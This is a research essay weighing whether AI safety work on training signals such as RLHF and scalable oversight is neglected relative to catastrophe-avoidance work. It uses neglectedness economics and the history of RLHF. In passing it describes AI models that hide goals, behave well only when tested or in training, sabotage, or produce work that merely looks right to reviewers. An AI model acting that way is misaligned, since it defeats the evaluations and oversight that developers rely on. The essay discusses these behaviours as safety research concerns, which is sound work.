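# Commercial Incentives and Neglected AI Safety Research: Training Signals versus Catastrophe Avoidance

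## Training signals, rare catastrophes and commercial incentives

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the systems. A good deal of that work would probably continue even if the companies cared only about revenue, since a model that does what its users want is a better product. Researchers and funders motivated by safety therefore have to decide whether to work on research that a developer will pay for anyway.

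One view is that developers will look after the training signal (the scores, preferences or corrections from which a model learns which outputs are good), so safety-motivated people should work on rare catastrophic failures, which no customer pays to prevent. The usual reply is that customers also don't pay for oversight of work they cannot judge, which would leave part of the training signal just as neglected (short of resources relative to its importance). Assessing either claim requires knowing how developers make a training signal and why anyone would separate it from catastrophes.

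### How people's judgements become a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word of internet text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) narrows that gap by training the model towards outputs that people rate highly. RLHF began as a safety technique, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses it as its example of safety work that also improves a product. Paul Christiano and colleagues pioneered it in 2017 on Atari games and robot agents, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), and OpenAI scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with the InstructGPT models. Manning's *The RLHF Book* describes how it grew from a niche research topic into one of the central mechanisms shaping AI systems.

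The InstructGPT work is still a good example of the steps. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to prompts. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, so that its outputs would be good enough to be worth comparing.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that outputs are compared in pairs because people give marks out of ten inconsistently, and that people aren't asked about every output because of the cost.

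To save that cost, the researchers trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts how evaluators would score an output. It takes in a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number r(x, y). If the contractor preferred output y₁ to output y₂, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the gap between the two scores becomes a predicted probability. Suppose the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser. It has then put 88% on the choice the contractor actually made, and the loss is about 0.13. With the same gap in the wrong direction the loss is about 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, after which the reward model can score outputs that no person has ever read.

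The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 here), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates what people like, so optimising hard enough against it tends to produce outputs that score well without being good. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

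In this last step, the model learns which answers are good or bad only through the reward model, so flaws in the feedback affect how the model behaves. For instance, InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The feedback was also noisy, as contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Contractors generally skipped items they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible for a writing assistant in 2022, but it provides no training signal on the tasks where a much more capable model would most need one.

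### Low stakes and catastrophes

In 2021 Christiano proposed splitting alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, into one part that covers low-stakes decisions and another that covers the handling of catastrophes. A situation is low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much. In such a situation, developers can let a system make mistakes, collect data on them and retrain it without losing much in the meantime.

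A more common division separates finding a good objective from getting the system to adopt it. Christiano told Daniel Filan in an interview that he prefers his own division because low stakes are a fact about the world in which the system operates. If a researcher instead assumes that the system will adopt whatever objective it was trained on, that may assume away most of the problem without the researcher noticing.

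The low-stakes part also has a fairly exact goal, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates as reaching a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. Here ρ is the largest harm one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining (counted in decisions), T is the number of decisions, and O(·) means "up to a constant factor".

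The bound comes from counting only the loss that each decision itself causes. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and acts perfectly from then on, and let yₜ be the actual output and yₜ* the aligned model's output. Then Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*) = Uₜ(yₜ), because both sides describe the same history followed by perfect behaviour. The total shortfall is therefore the sum over all steps of Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ), in which no term can exceed ρ. For convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley to descend into), online learning theory guarantees that a learner that keeps updating holds this sum to the order of √T. Neural networks are not convex, so for them Christiano offers a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

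If ρ = 1 and k = 30, and we ignore the constants, the bound on total loss after 10,000 decisions is 30 × 100 = 3,000, or 0.3 per decision. After 1,000,000 decisions it is 30,000, or 0.03 per decision. The bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so if a system runs for long enough, its average performance gets as close as you like to that of the aligned one.

Now suppose one of those million decisions could cause a million units of harm. The bound uses the largest possible harm, so ρ = 1,000,000 and the permitted loss at T = 1,000,000 is 30,000 per decision. That is more than the ordinary decisions are worth, so the bound rules out nothing. Getting the permitted loss back to 0.03 would take 10¹⁸ decisions. Even this calculation is optimistic, because an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody to do the retraining and prevent the later decisions that were supposed to average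 out the loss.

Average performance can hide such a failure completely. Christiano's example to Filan was a system that works well except that once in every quadrillion decisions it starts killing people. A test of a million decisions has about one chance in a billion of including the bad one. The catastrophe half of the split is therefore a different problem. Even if people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one, or can trust their assessments of how good an action is, they still have to build a system that never causes a catastrophe, including in circumstances that its training did not cover.

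Developers have some control over whether a few errors can cause great harm. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. They argue that a few wrong outputs could do only limited damage there. They acknowledge that this argument does not hold when a small number of errors can cause great harm. Retraining along the way then no longer protects anyone, and the developer needs some guarantee that the model is not behaving well in training only to behave differently later.

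Low stakes do not guarantee safety, because the bound assumes a perfect training objective, and real objectives come from people with limited time and knowledge. Christiano warned that even in a world with so many safeguards that nothing important can change quickly, AI systems could still ruin it through thousands of small changes if people cannot understand what those changes are doing. He described to Filan a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable. Retraining would not fix this, because it corrects only the errors that somebody has scored as errors.

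*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a more specific version, in which AI agents carry out safety research for people to review. Training on reviewers' approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers miss. The developer could end up releasing a dangerous model because of a persuasive but wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system had schemed to bring this about. A poor training signal can therefore itself lead to catastrophe, by a slower route than the one-in-a-quadrillion failure. Christiano doubts that the techniques that eventually work will divide neatly between his two halves. He treats the split as a way to choose what to work on, and this section uses it the same way.

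### The two kinds of research

Researchers who work on training signals try to make feedback accurate, including on tasks that people find hard to judge. Some extend the recipe above, for example by scaling up models of human preference (*WorldPM*, 2025). Others build process reward models, which score each step of reasoning as well as the final answer. The evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and code, as the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and open-ended work often has no checkable label for each step.

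Debate is a more speculative example. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person decides who won. Judging the debate may be easier than answering the question. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. So far, the benefit has not carried over to cases where judges have all or nearly all of the debaters' information. This is a serious limitation because a person judging a very capable system may have all the information and still not understand it.

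Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let people, often with help from AI, judge work they could not judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted a little: *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making effective use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. Any company wants to spend less on human labour, so there is a commercial incentive to solve the 2016 problem, but it is disputed whether there is one to solve the 2022 problem. *Comprehension Audits* also finds no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research says that basic scalable oversight has worked better than he expected,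 though less effort has gone into developing it than he had hoped.

The dispute is about hard-to-check tasks, which have no quick test of correctness and on which experts may disagree. A task can be vague but still easy to check. It is difficult to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can see whether it is one. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with judging what an experiment on one model implies about another, where people may make systematic errors. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the difficulty as one of establishing ground truth. Someone overseeing a less capable system can read the transcript, work out what went wrong and fix it, but that check is no longer reliable when the system is smarter than its overseer.

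Catastrophe-avoidance research is work on preventing rare actions whose harm is too large or too fast to correct by retraining. The most direct example is adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train it on those inputs. The aim is to find rare failures before they would otherwise occur. The method is weak against failures whose triggers nobody can construct in advance.

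Another approach is to test for hidden goals by putting a model in situations where a concealed aim would change its behaviour. Anthropic's published alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 covered sabotage capability and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence that it has no hidden goals. By July 2026 such assessments were part of the company's case for releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties relative to Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

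Interpretability-based audits look for the same problems inside the model. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and co-workers found features inside a medium-sized language model that correspond to concepts such as deception and power-seeking. Turning these features up or down changed the model's behaviour. Templeton's team said the approach could plausibly become useful for making models safer, but did not claim to have done so.

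Some projects belong to both kinds of research. For example, adversarial training needs a judge that can identify which outputs would be catastrophic, and improving that judge also improves the training signal.

### Narrow and broad commercial incentives

The claim that "developers will pay for it anyway" is ambiguous about why they would pay, and several of the later disagreements depend on that ambiguity. Delaney and colleagues consider three reasons a company might do safety research: usefulness, reputation and regulation. Usefulness alone can be called the narrow commercial incentive, where a firm does the research because it makes its products, or its own research, more capable. The broad commercial incentive adds reputation, recruitment, regulation and liability.

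RLHF easily passes the narrow test. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model, a conclusion that a firm with no interest in safety would also have reached.

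Delaney and colleagues think safety evaluations may teach a company something about making models more capable, but they attribute the incentive to do them largely to regulators and the wish to show that a system is safe. Companies may even have a narrow incentive to avoid research on curbing power-seeking, since an agent that holds back from acquiring resources could be worth less to customers, although liability for serious accidents gives them a reason to pursue it. Debate is too immature to improve current products or a company's reputation, and corporate decision-makers find work that needs years more research unattractive.

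The claim that markets ignore catastrophes is therefore much easier to defend for the narrow incentive than for the broad one. Under the broad incentive, whether the claim holds depends on what the law requires and what the public notices, and both can change within a few years. Neither incentive includes the values of a company's founders and staff. Delaney and colleagues left these values out of their analysis, partly because it is unclear how they would affect research priorities and partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

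A company that wants to satisfy a regulator or reassure the public benefits when its model passes an evaluation, so Delaney and colleagues worry that companies will make their evaluations too easy. Commercial incentives could then produce plenty of work labelled as catastrophe avoidance, but little that would find a dangerous model.

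## What neglectedness means and how to estimate it

A company's reasons for funding research don't settle whether anyone else should fund it too. A problem may attract plenty of money and still need more, or attract almost none because there is nothing useful to spend it on. The usual approach to this question comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Holden Karnofsky devised this approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. It began as an informal search for problems that are important, tractable and neglected.

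### The three-factor formula

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, turns these into ratios that multiply to give what a funder wants to know:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar makes, so it depends only on how many resources the problem already has. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. The percentage increase from an extra dollar is therefore over 3,000 times as large for work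 on factory farming as for global health.

Under this definition, a very neglected problem can also be trivial or hopeless. The earlier sense, having few resources relative to importance, is more useful for choosing research, as long as it also counts the resources a problem is likely to receive in future. The rest of this report uses "neglected" in that sense except when discussing the formula itself.

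The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that the middle terms cancel, so the equation would hold with any quantity in their place. This is true, but the formula can still help when the separate ratios are easier to guess than their product. It is unnecessary when someone can directly estimate what a grant would achieve, but nobody can do that for most AI safety research.

### Logarithmic returns

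To get numbers from the formula, we need to know how returns change as a field grows. The standard assumption is that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Total benefit then grows like V ln R, where V is the field's importance and R is its resources. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of that curve, V/R, so if R doubles, the next dollar does half as much good. The model treats all fields as equally tractable unless we adjust V for the differences.

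Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect this pattern. A field might have many separate problems whose difficulties cover several orders of magnitude, with hard problems no more valuable on average than easy ones. For example, ten problems might take about 1 researcher-year each, ten about 10 and ten about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest would spend 10 researcher-years on the easy group, 100 on the middle group and 1,000 on the hard group, and get about the same benefit from each group.

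The pattern roughly holds even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modeled this case in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. As effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the value of extra work fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a later essay, also supports the rule with data on drug approvals and historical research progress, among other things. The rule is least reliable when a field is just starting or nearly finished.

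### How finely to divide a field

Suppose, using invented figures, that training-signal research has an importance of 10 and receives $2,000m, while catastrophe-avoidance research has an importance of 4 and receives $100m. An extra $1m is then worth 10/2,000 = 0.005 in training-signal research and 4/100 = 0.04 in catastrophe avoidance. The extra money is worth eight times as much in catastrophe avoidance, even though that field has the lower importance score.

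Now suppose that only $50m of the $2,000m goes to hard-to-check tasks, and that these tasks carry 6 of the 10 units of importance.

| Field | V | R ($m) | Value of an extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training-signal research | 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 |
| Catastrophe avoidance | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Training signals for hard-to-check tasks | 6 | 50 | 0.12 |
| All other training-signal research | 4 | 1,950 | 0.002 |

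The ranking has reversed even though spending is unchanged. If a funder spreads $1m across training-signal research in the same proportions as existing spending, $25,000 goes to hard-to-check tasks and adds 0.003, and $975,000 goes to everything else and adds 0.002. The total is 0.005, as before. So V/R for a whole field is the return on a dollar spread in those proportions, and a funder who can pick the project has no reason to spread money that way.

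*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors, 2023) gives a real example of this structure: nuclear war gets a fair amount of attention, but preparations for growing food in a nuclear winter get very little.

Somebody who favours catastrophe avoidance can do the same. If $10m of that field's $100m goes to a topic that carries 2 of the field's 4 units, an extra $1m there is worth 0.2 units, and catastrophe avoidance is ahead again. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to beat broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. A fair comparison has to divide both fields about equally finely, preferably into pieces that match the choices people face, such as which project to fund or which team to join.

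It also has to use the same boundary for V and R. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes people dividing the importance of a broad mission by the spending on one narrow approach. In the invented example, this mistake would credit the $50m with all 10 units and give 0.2 instead of 0.12.

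The size of the gaps also depends on the curve. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* covers a family of curves in which the value of the next dollar falls as 1/R^η, where η = 1 gives logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell with η = 0.375. With that value and the same invented figures, catastrophe avoidance comes out ahead of training-signal research as a whole by a factor of only 1.2, and behind hard-to-check tasks by a factor of 2 rather than 3. I would therefore read very little into a lead of less than two or three times. Replying to that essay, Cotton-Barratt wondered whether funding research might follow a different curve from solving research problems, since there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund.

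### Future spending and the value of being early

Neglect matters because of diminishing returns and also because of counterfactual impact, which Donny Feng treats separately. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. It tends to be smaller in a crowded field, where someone else is more likely to do the same work anyway.

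When research would be done anyway, extra funding usually makes it happen sooner. Cotton-Barratt models an extra dollar as bringing a solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the field's annual spending in dollars. If the field spends $50m a year, an extra $1m brings the solution about a week closer. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth B/R, which has the same form as V/R.

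In this model, the R that matters is spending in the year the solution arrives. Suppose spending in the $50m field doubles every year and the field would solve its problem in year five, when it spends $1,600m. An extra $1m today then brings the solution forward by about five and a half hours. A field with little funding now can therefore be a poor choice if companies are about to spend heavily on it. *ITN 201* advises particular care with problems that are gaining attention or that people will automate as soon as they can, and AI safety research may well fit both descriptions.

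Anyone estimating neglectedness also needs to specify whether R means annual spending or everything a field has ever spent. A field whose spending grows 10% a year has spent about 11 times its current annual budget in total, while one whose spending doubles every year has spent only twice its budget. Two fields with equal annual budgets could therefore differ more than fivefold in how much of the easy work is already done.

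Speeding up work that would happen anyway can still be valuable, especially when there is a deadline. Suppose that, without help, a method for preventing some catastrophic failure will be ready in three years, and that systems dangerous enough to need it are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten. The method has a 70% chance of being ready first. Finishing six months sooner raises that to 75%. If the systems will arrive within five years, the same six months raises the chance from 40% to 50%. Shorter timelines can therefore make each month more valuable. But if the method is ten years away and the systems are at most five, finishing six months sooner makes no difference.

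Deadlines also weaken the argument from future spending, because money that arrives after dangerous systems do cannot help prepare for them. Developing a safety method sooner can also do harm, since the same method may make models more capable sooner. This is part of the dispute over RLHF.

All this assumes that other funders carry on as before. Cotton-Barratt makes this assumption for simplicity but thinks it could fail in either direction. Other funders might take new money as a sign that a field is worthwhile and give more, or they might see that the best opportunities have gone and leave. Suppose a developer cuts its own spending on a project by $600,000 when outsiders contribute $1m. The outsiders have then added only $400,000 to the project. The developer might do some good with the money it saved, but if it spends that money on product features, the spending may do nothing for safety.

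### Increasing returns in small fields

V/R fails for the smallest fields, because at R = 0 it implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable. *A cause can be too neglected* (Saulius, 2020) describes this problem in animal welfare, where seemingly nobody worked on issues like baitfish. The first people to work on a problem have to build up knowledge from nothing, hire beginners and win over supporters who have never heard of it, so returns may rise for some time before they fall.

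Feng thinks that most fields follow this kind of S-shaped curve, and that some large ones are still on the steep part. His main example is solar power, which dominated the record $386 billion of global investment in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but supplies only about 7% of electricity. Each new installation helps lower costs and build the surrounding industry. If this is right, a rule that penalises crowded fields would steer money away from solar too early.

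How much set-up costs matter depends on who is deciding. A commenter on Saulius's essay pointed out that a funder with $20m can pay them and reach the better returns that follow. An individual choosing a career may not get that far. Saulius considers set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, because trying something new also reveals how promising it is.

*Against neglectedness* describes a harder case, where nearly all the value comes at the end. A vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody, and the essay suggests that AI safety may be similar if any remaining flaw is enough to cause disaster. The hour that completes such a project is no more valuable than any other hour the project needed, so it's unclear why returns should diminish.

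I think uncertainty answers most of this. Nobody knows in advance how much work a breakthrough will take, so each dollar has some chance of being the one that completes it. If we are equally unsure whether the job needs ten, a hundred or a thousand times the work done so far, that chance falls in inverse proportion to total spending. Expected returns are then roughly logarithmic, even though the actual result is all or nothing. This answer fails when people know roughly how much work is left, as with a large, half-built engineering project.

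### Neglect for good reasons

Sometimes a problem gets little money because money wouldn't help. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide but has very few research institutes working on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only when others neglect it for a bad reason, such as not caring about those who would benefit.

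Difficulty matters less than one might expect, provided that a solution is possible. For a single large problem, Cotton-Barratt's rough estimate of the value of an extra dollar is

pB / (R ln(y/z)),

where B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is annual spending, z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion he tried B = $1,000 billion, R = $5 billion and an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22 to society. If success needs a ten-thousandfold increase instead, the logarithm doubles and the dollar is still worth $11. If the chance of success is one in a thousand, however, the dollar is worth about 4 cents.

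Similar reasoning underlies a common rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by at most a factor of 100. *ITN 201* shows how to abuse this rule. Suppose a plan would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, tractability falls by at most a hundredfold under the rule, and the plan looks ten times better even though the same 100 people get the vaccine.

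Something like this could happen with the 6 units of importance in the invented example. If 5 of them concern systems too advanced for any of today's methods to help oversee, current work can address only 1 unit. An extra $1m is then worth 0.02, half as much as in catastrophe avoidance.

A company's decision not to fund a line of research is ambiguous in the same way. Perhaps customers won't pay for the benefit, in which case there may be good opportunities left for others. Or perhaps the company's researchers concluded that the method doesn't work. Debate could be an example of either, since it offers little to current products and has had mixed results in experiments.

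### Adjacent fields that may or may not count

R should include everyone whose work helps, whether or not they call it safety research. Counting them is often the hardest part of the estimate. Most progress on ageing, for instance, probably comes from biomedical researchers who were studying something else. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and then lowers the tractability score, reasoning that people working indirectly on the problem have already tried many of the promising ideas. Counting indirect effort at a discount should give about the same answer, as long as people do this for every field they compare.

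Around 2020, effective altruists debated whether academic AI research made AI safety less neglected than they had assumed. Those who thought it did estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, compared with at most several hundred people in the dedicated safety community. They estimated how much of the academic work was relevant to the safety of existing systems, and how much of that would also apply to far more advanced ones. They then assumed that this remaining work was 80% less effective than dedicated work. Even so, they estimated that academia's contribution was around the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's.

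Their critics agreed there was some overlap but thought the discount was too small, because people with other goals seldom make progress on the core problems. One guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work by value. Another participant was unsure whether research done without the risk in mind loses 10% of its value or 98%. If 900 academics (an invented figure) did relevant work, they would be equivalent to 810 dedicated researchers at the lower discount and 18 at the higher one, a difference that better headcounts would not resolve.

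Two other replies apply beyond academia. First, every cause has related fields, so they affect a comparison between two causes only if they help one more than the other. The large academic literature on animals, for example, doesn't mean that animal welfare has enough resources. Second, progress on one part of a problem makes up for neglect of another only if the first can replace the second. Neglecting one of two oversight methods is harmless if both do the same job, but if a safe system needs both an accurate training signal and protection against rare failures, no amount of progress on the training signal will provide that protection.

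Training-signal research is closely related to an unusually large body of work that developers do for their products. In the invented example, hard-to-check tasks received $50m directly, while the rest of training-signal research received $1,950m. If a tenth of that other work carries over to hard-to-check tasks, the effective R is $245m and an extra $1m is worth about 0.024, less than the 0.04 for catastrophe avoidance. The two values are equal when about 5% carries over. If some work from related fields, such as ordinary computer security, also carries over to catastrophe avoidance, the break-even point is higher than 5%.

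## The argument for leaving the training signal to developers

Some of the work that developers do for their products also helps with the problems that worry safety researchers. If enough of it does, those researchers could do more good elsewhere. The full argument for going elsewhere has five premises:

1. More accurate feedback makes AI products better.
2. Developers will therefore pay for research on feedback.
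3. The research they pay for is the research that safety needs.
4. Rare catastrophes put no comparable pressure on developers.
5. Extra effort does most good where nobody else will make it.

If all of these hold, safety-motivated people should leave the training signal to developers and work on catastrophe avoidance.

The premise that better feedback improves products would be false if customers couldn't tell, or didn't care, which of two models had learned from the more accurate feedback. Even if the premise is true, developers may not pay for the research, because a company may prefer to wait and copy its rivals. A method that clearly improved products, but that only outsiders or employees with other motives were willing to develop, would be evidence against premise 2. It would hurt the argument almost as much if developers paid for the work only after dangerous systems had arrived.

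The claim about catastrophes is also empirical. Evidence that customers, insurers or regulators already make developers spend heavily on preventing rare failures could refute it. Premise 3 mixes fact with judgement. An experiment can show whether a reward model built for a chatbot still scores answers correctly on tasks that its evaluators found hard, but people also have to decide which tasks matter for safety.

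Premise 5 mostly follows from diminishing returns, so it fails where returns increase or where the neglected work is hopeless. The conclusion therefore needs an unlisted assumption that safety-motivated people can make progress on catastrophe avoidance.

### Who has argued this way

People usually make the argument in passing, and some only tentatively. One clear version comes from a 2022 discussion, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had called RLHF actively harmful. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks, who now works at Anthropic, took him to mean that RLHF trains systems to look good to reviewers, which could mislead people into thinking they had solved alignment. Marks thought RLHF might still be one ingredient of a solution.

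A commenter then suggested that safety researchers needn't be the ones to work on RLHF, because big AI companies would use human feedback by default to make their systems do what they ask. Safety researchers could spend their limited time on the ways RLHF might prove insufficient, such as a model learning to do whatever earns positive feedback instead of what people want. The commenter hadn't thought about this much, though, and did not hold the view.

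The respondent, probably Marks, agreed with the argument as a general heuristic but added caveats. RLHF research might be useful enough for alignment to be worth doing even in a crowded field. Safety researchers might also do it differently. Redwood Research, for example, wanted a model that would almost never continue a story with someone getting hurt. According to Marks, the target was an error rate of around 10⁻³⁰, and he had heard that Redwood didn't reach it. A company selling a writing assistant would have no reason to aim for a rate nearly that low. Redwood was working on both the training signal and rare failures, so it's unclear whether the five premises favour a project like this.

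Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter worried that early RLHF work helps companies get products to market sooner and frees their staff to make AI systems more capable in other ways. Someone else gave the example of the Beijing Academy of AI, predicting that when its language models misbehave, its researchers will try RLHF, find that it only partly works, and want to know what else goes wrong. This person thought it would be good if a literature on that already existed. The first commenter found this reasonable but suspected that the effect would be too small to justify the work.

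The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, made the commercial case more systematically in 2020. He scored ten fields out of 10 for how much they help to prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each field had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. Six of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

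| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He uses "neglect" to mean a lack of adequate technical progress, so a well-funded field could still score highly.

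Preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, has the lowest score or ties for it in every column. For commercial reasons, Critch expected that it would not be neglected at all by 2030. Advertisers have always needed to know what people want, and he expected that if a new way of training AI replaced reinforcement learning, preference learning for the new method would soon follow. He makes much the same argument about robustness, because a company can't sell a system that breaks when conditions change.

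Preference learning ranks low because of its low helpfulness score as well as commercial interest in it. If we multiply helpfulness by neglect in 2020, which Critch doesn't do, accountability gets 56 and preference learning gets 1. Accountability scores 8 times higher on helpfulness and 7 times higher on neglect. With the 2015 scores, the products are 64 and 5, and nearly all of the gap comes from helpfulness. Critch thinks the most likely use of preference learning is to model consumers well enough to sell them things. He also thinks that progress in alignment leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

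Critch rejects premise 3 because he doesn't think safety needs much of this research, yet he still advises people to leave it alone. Someone else could reject the same premise because they think safety needs a kind of feedback research that companies won't do, and they would give the opposite advice. So even if premise 3 is false, we need to know why it is false before we can say whether people should leave this research to developers.

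Critch's ratings also cast some doubt on premise 4. He expects companies to fund robustness to unfamiliar conditions, which is close to catastrophe avoidance, though they may be interested only in failures common enough to annoy customers. He also expected interpretability to be much less neglected by 2030, because companies would use it to speed up their own development. Critch would send people to accountability, interpretability and computational social choice (the use of algorithms for group decisions). Lawmakers tend to demand only what looks technically achievable, and a company will find it harder to call a rule impossible if researchers have already published a way to meet it. He therefore supports the argument's assumptions about companies but doesn't accept its conclusion.

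Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, instead look for problems that people can study without causing a capabilities externality, which occurs when safety research also makes AI more capable or more profitable. They count power-averseness (getting systems not to seek power) among the extremely neglected topics. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) similarly recommends work that improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. By this standard, the commercial value of better feedback is a reason not to work on it, even if nobody else is about to do so.

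### RLHF as a test of the argument

RLHF is the best available historical test of this argument, because safety-motivated researchers developed it and companies then built products on it. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, when most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to real people. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to use RLHF as a step towards debate, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019. Some of the team then began applying the results in production, which became the InstructGPT work.

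The InstructGPT results support the premise that better feedback makes better products. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction from the time, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because its small model had compared so well with GPT-3. Whether developers will pay for such research is harder to assess, since the people who did this work had other reasons for doing it.

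Christiano defended the RLHF work in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. He had never doubted that somebody would eventually do RLHF, so he and his colleagues had changed only when it happened. Talking to people at OpenAI before he began had convinced him that somebody would try reinforcement learning on language models. If the industry had gone without RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

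Christiano thought developing RLHF earlier was valuable because researchers need basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. It is difficult to interest anyone in a speculative flaw of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. A working system also gives better evidence about risks than arguments do. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate tasks that are too hard to evaluate alone, uses the same machinery as RLHF, and so does debate. Researchers who had built RLHF would know more about building these more complicated methods. In the 2022 thread, Christiano had described the problems remaining after RLHF as mistakes in people's evaluations and high-stakes decisions for which good average performance isn't enough. These are roughly the two parts into which he divides alignment.

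Critics usually object that this work made AI more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should account for only a small share of its progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but outside the top 10. He estimated that the work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or perhaps a few days.

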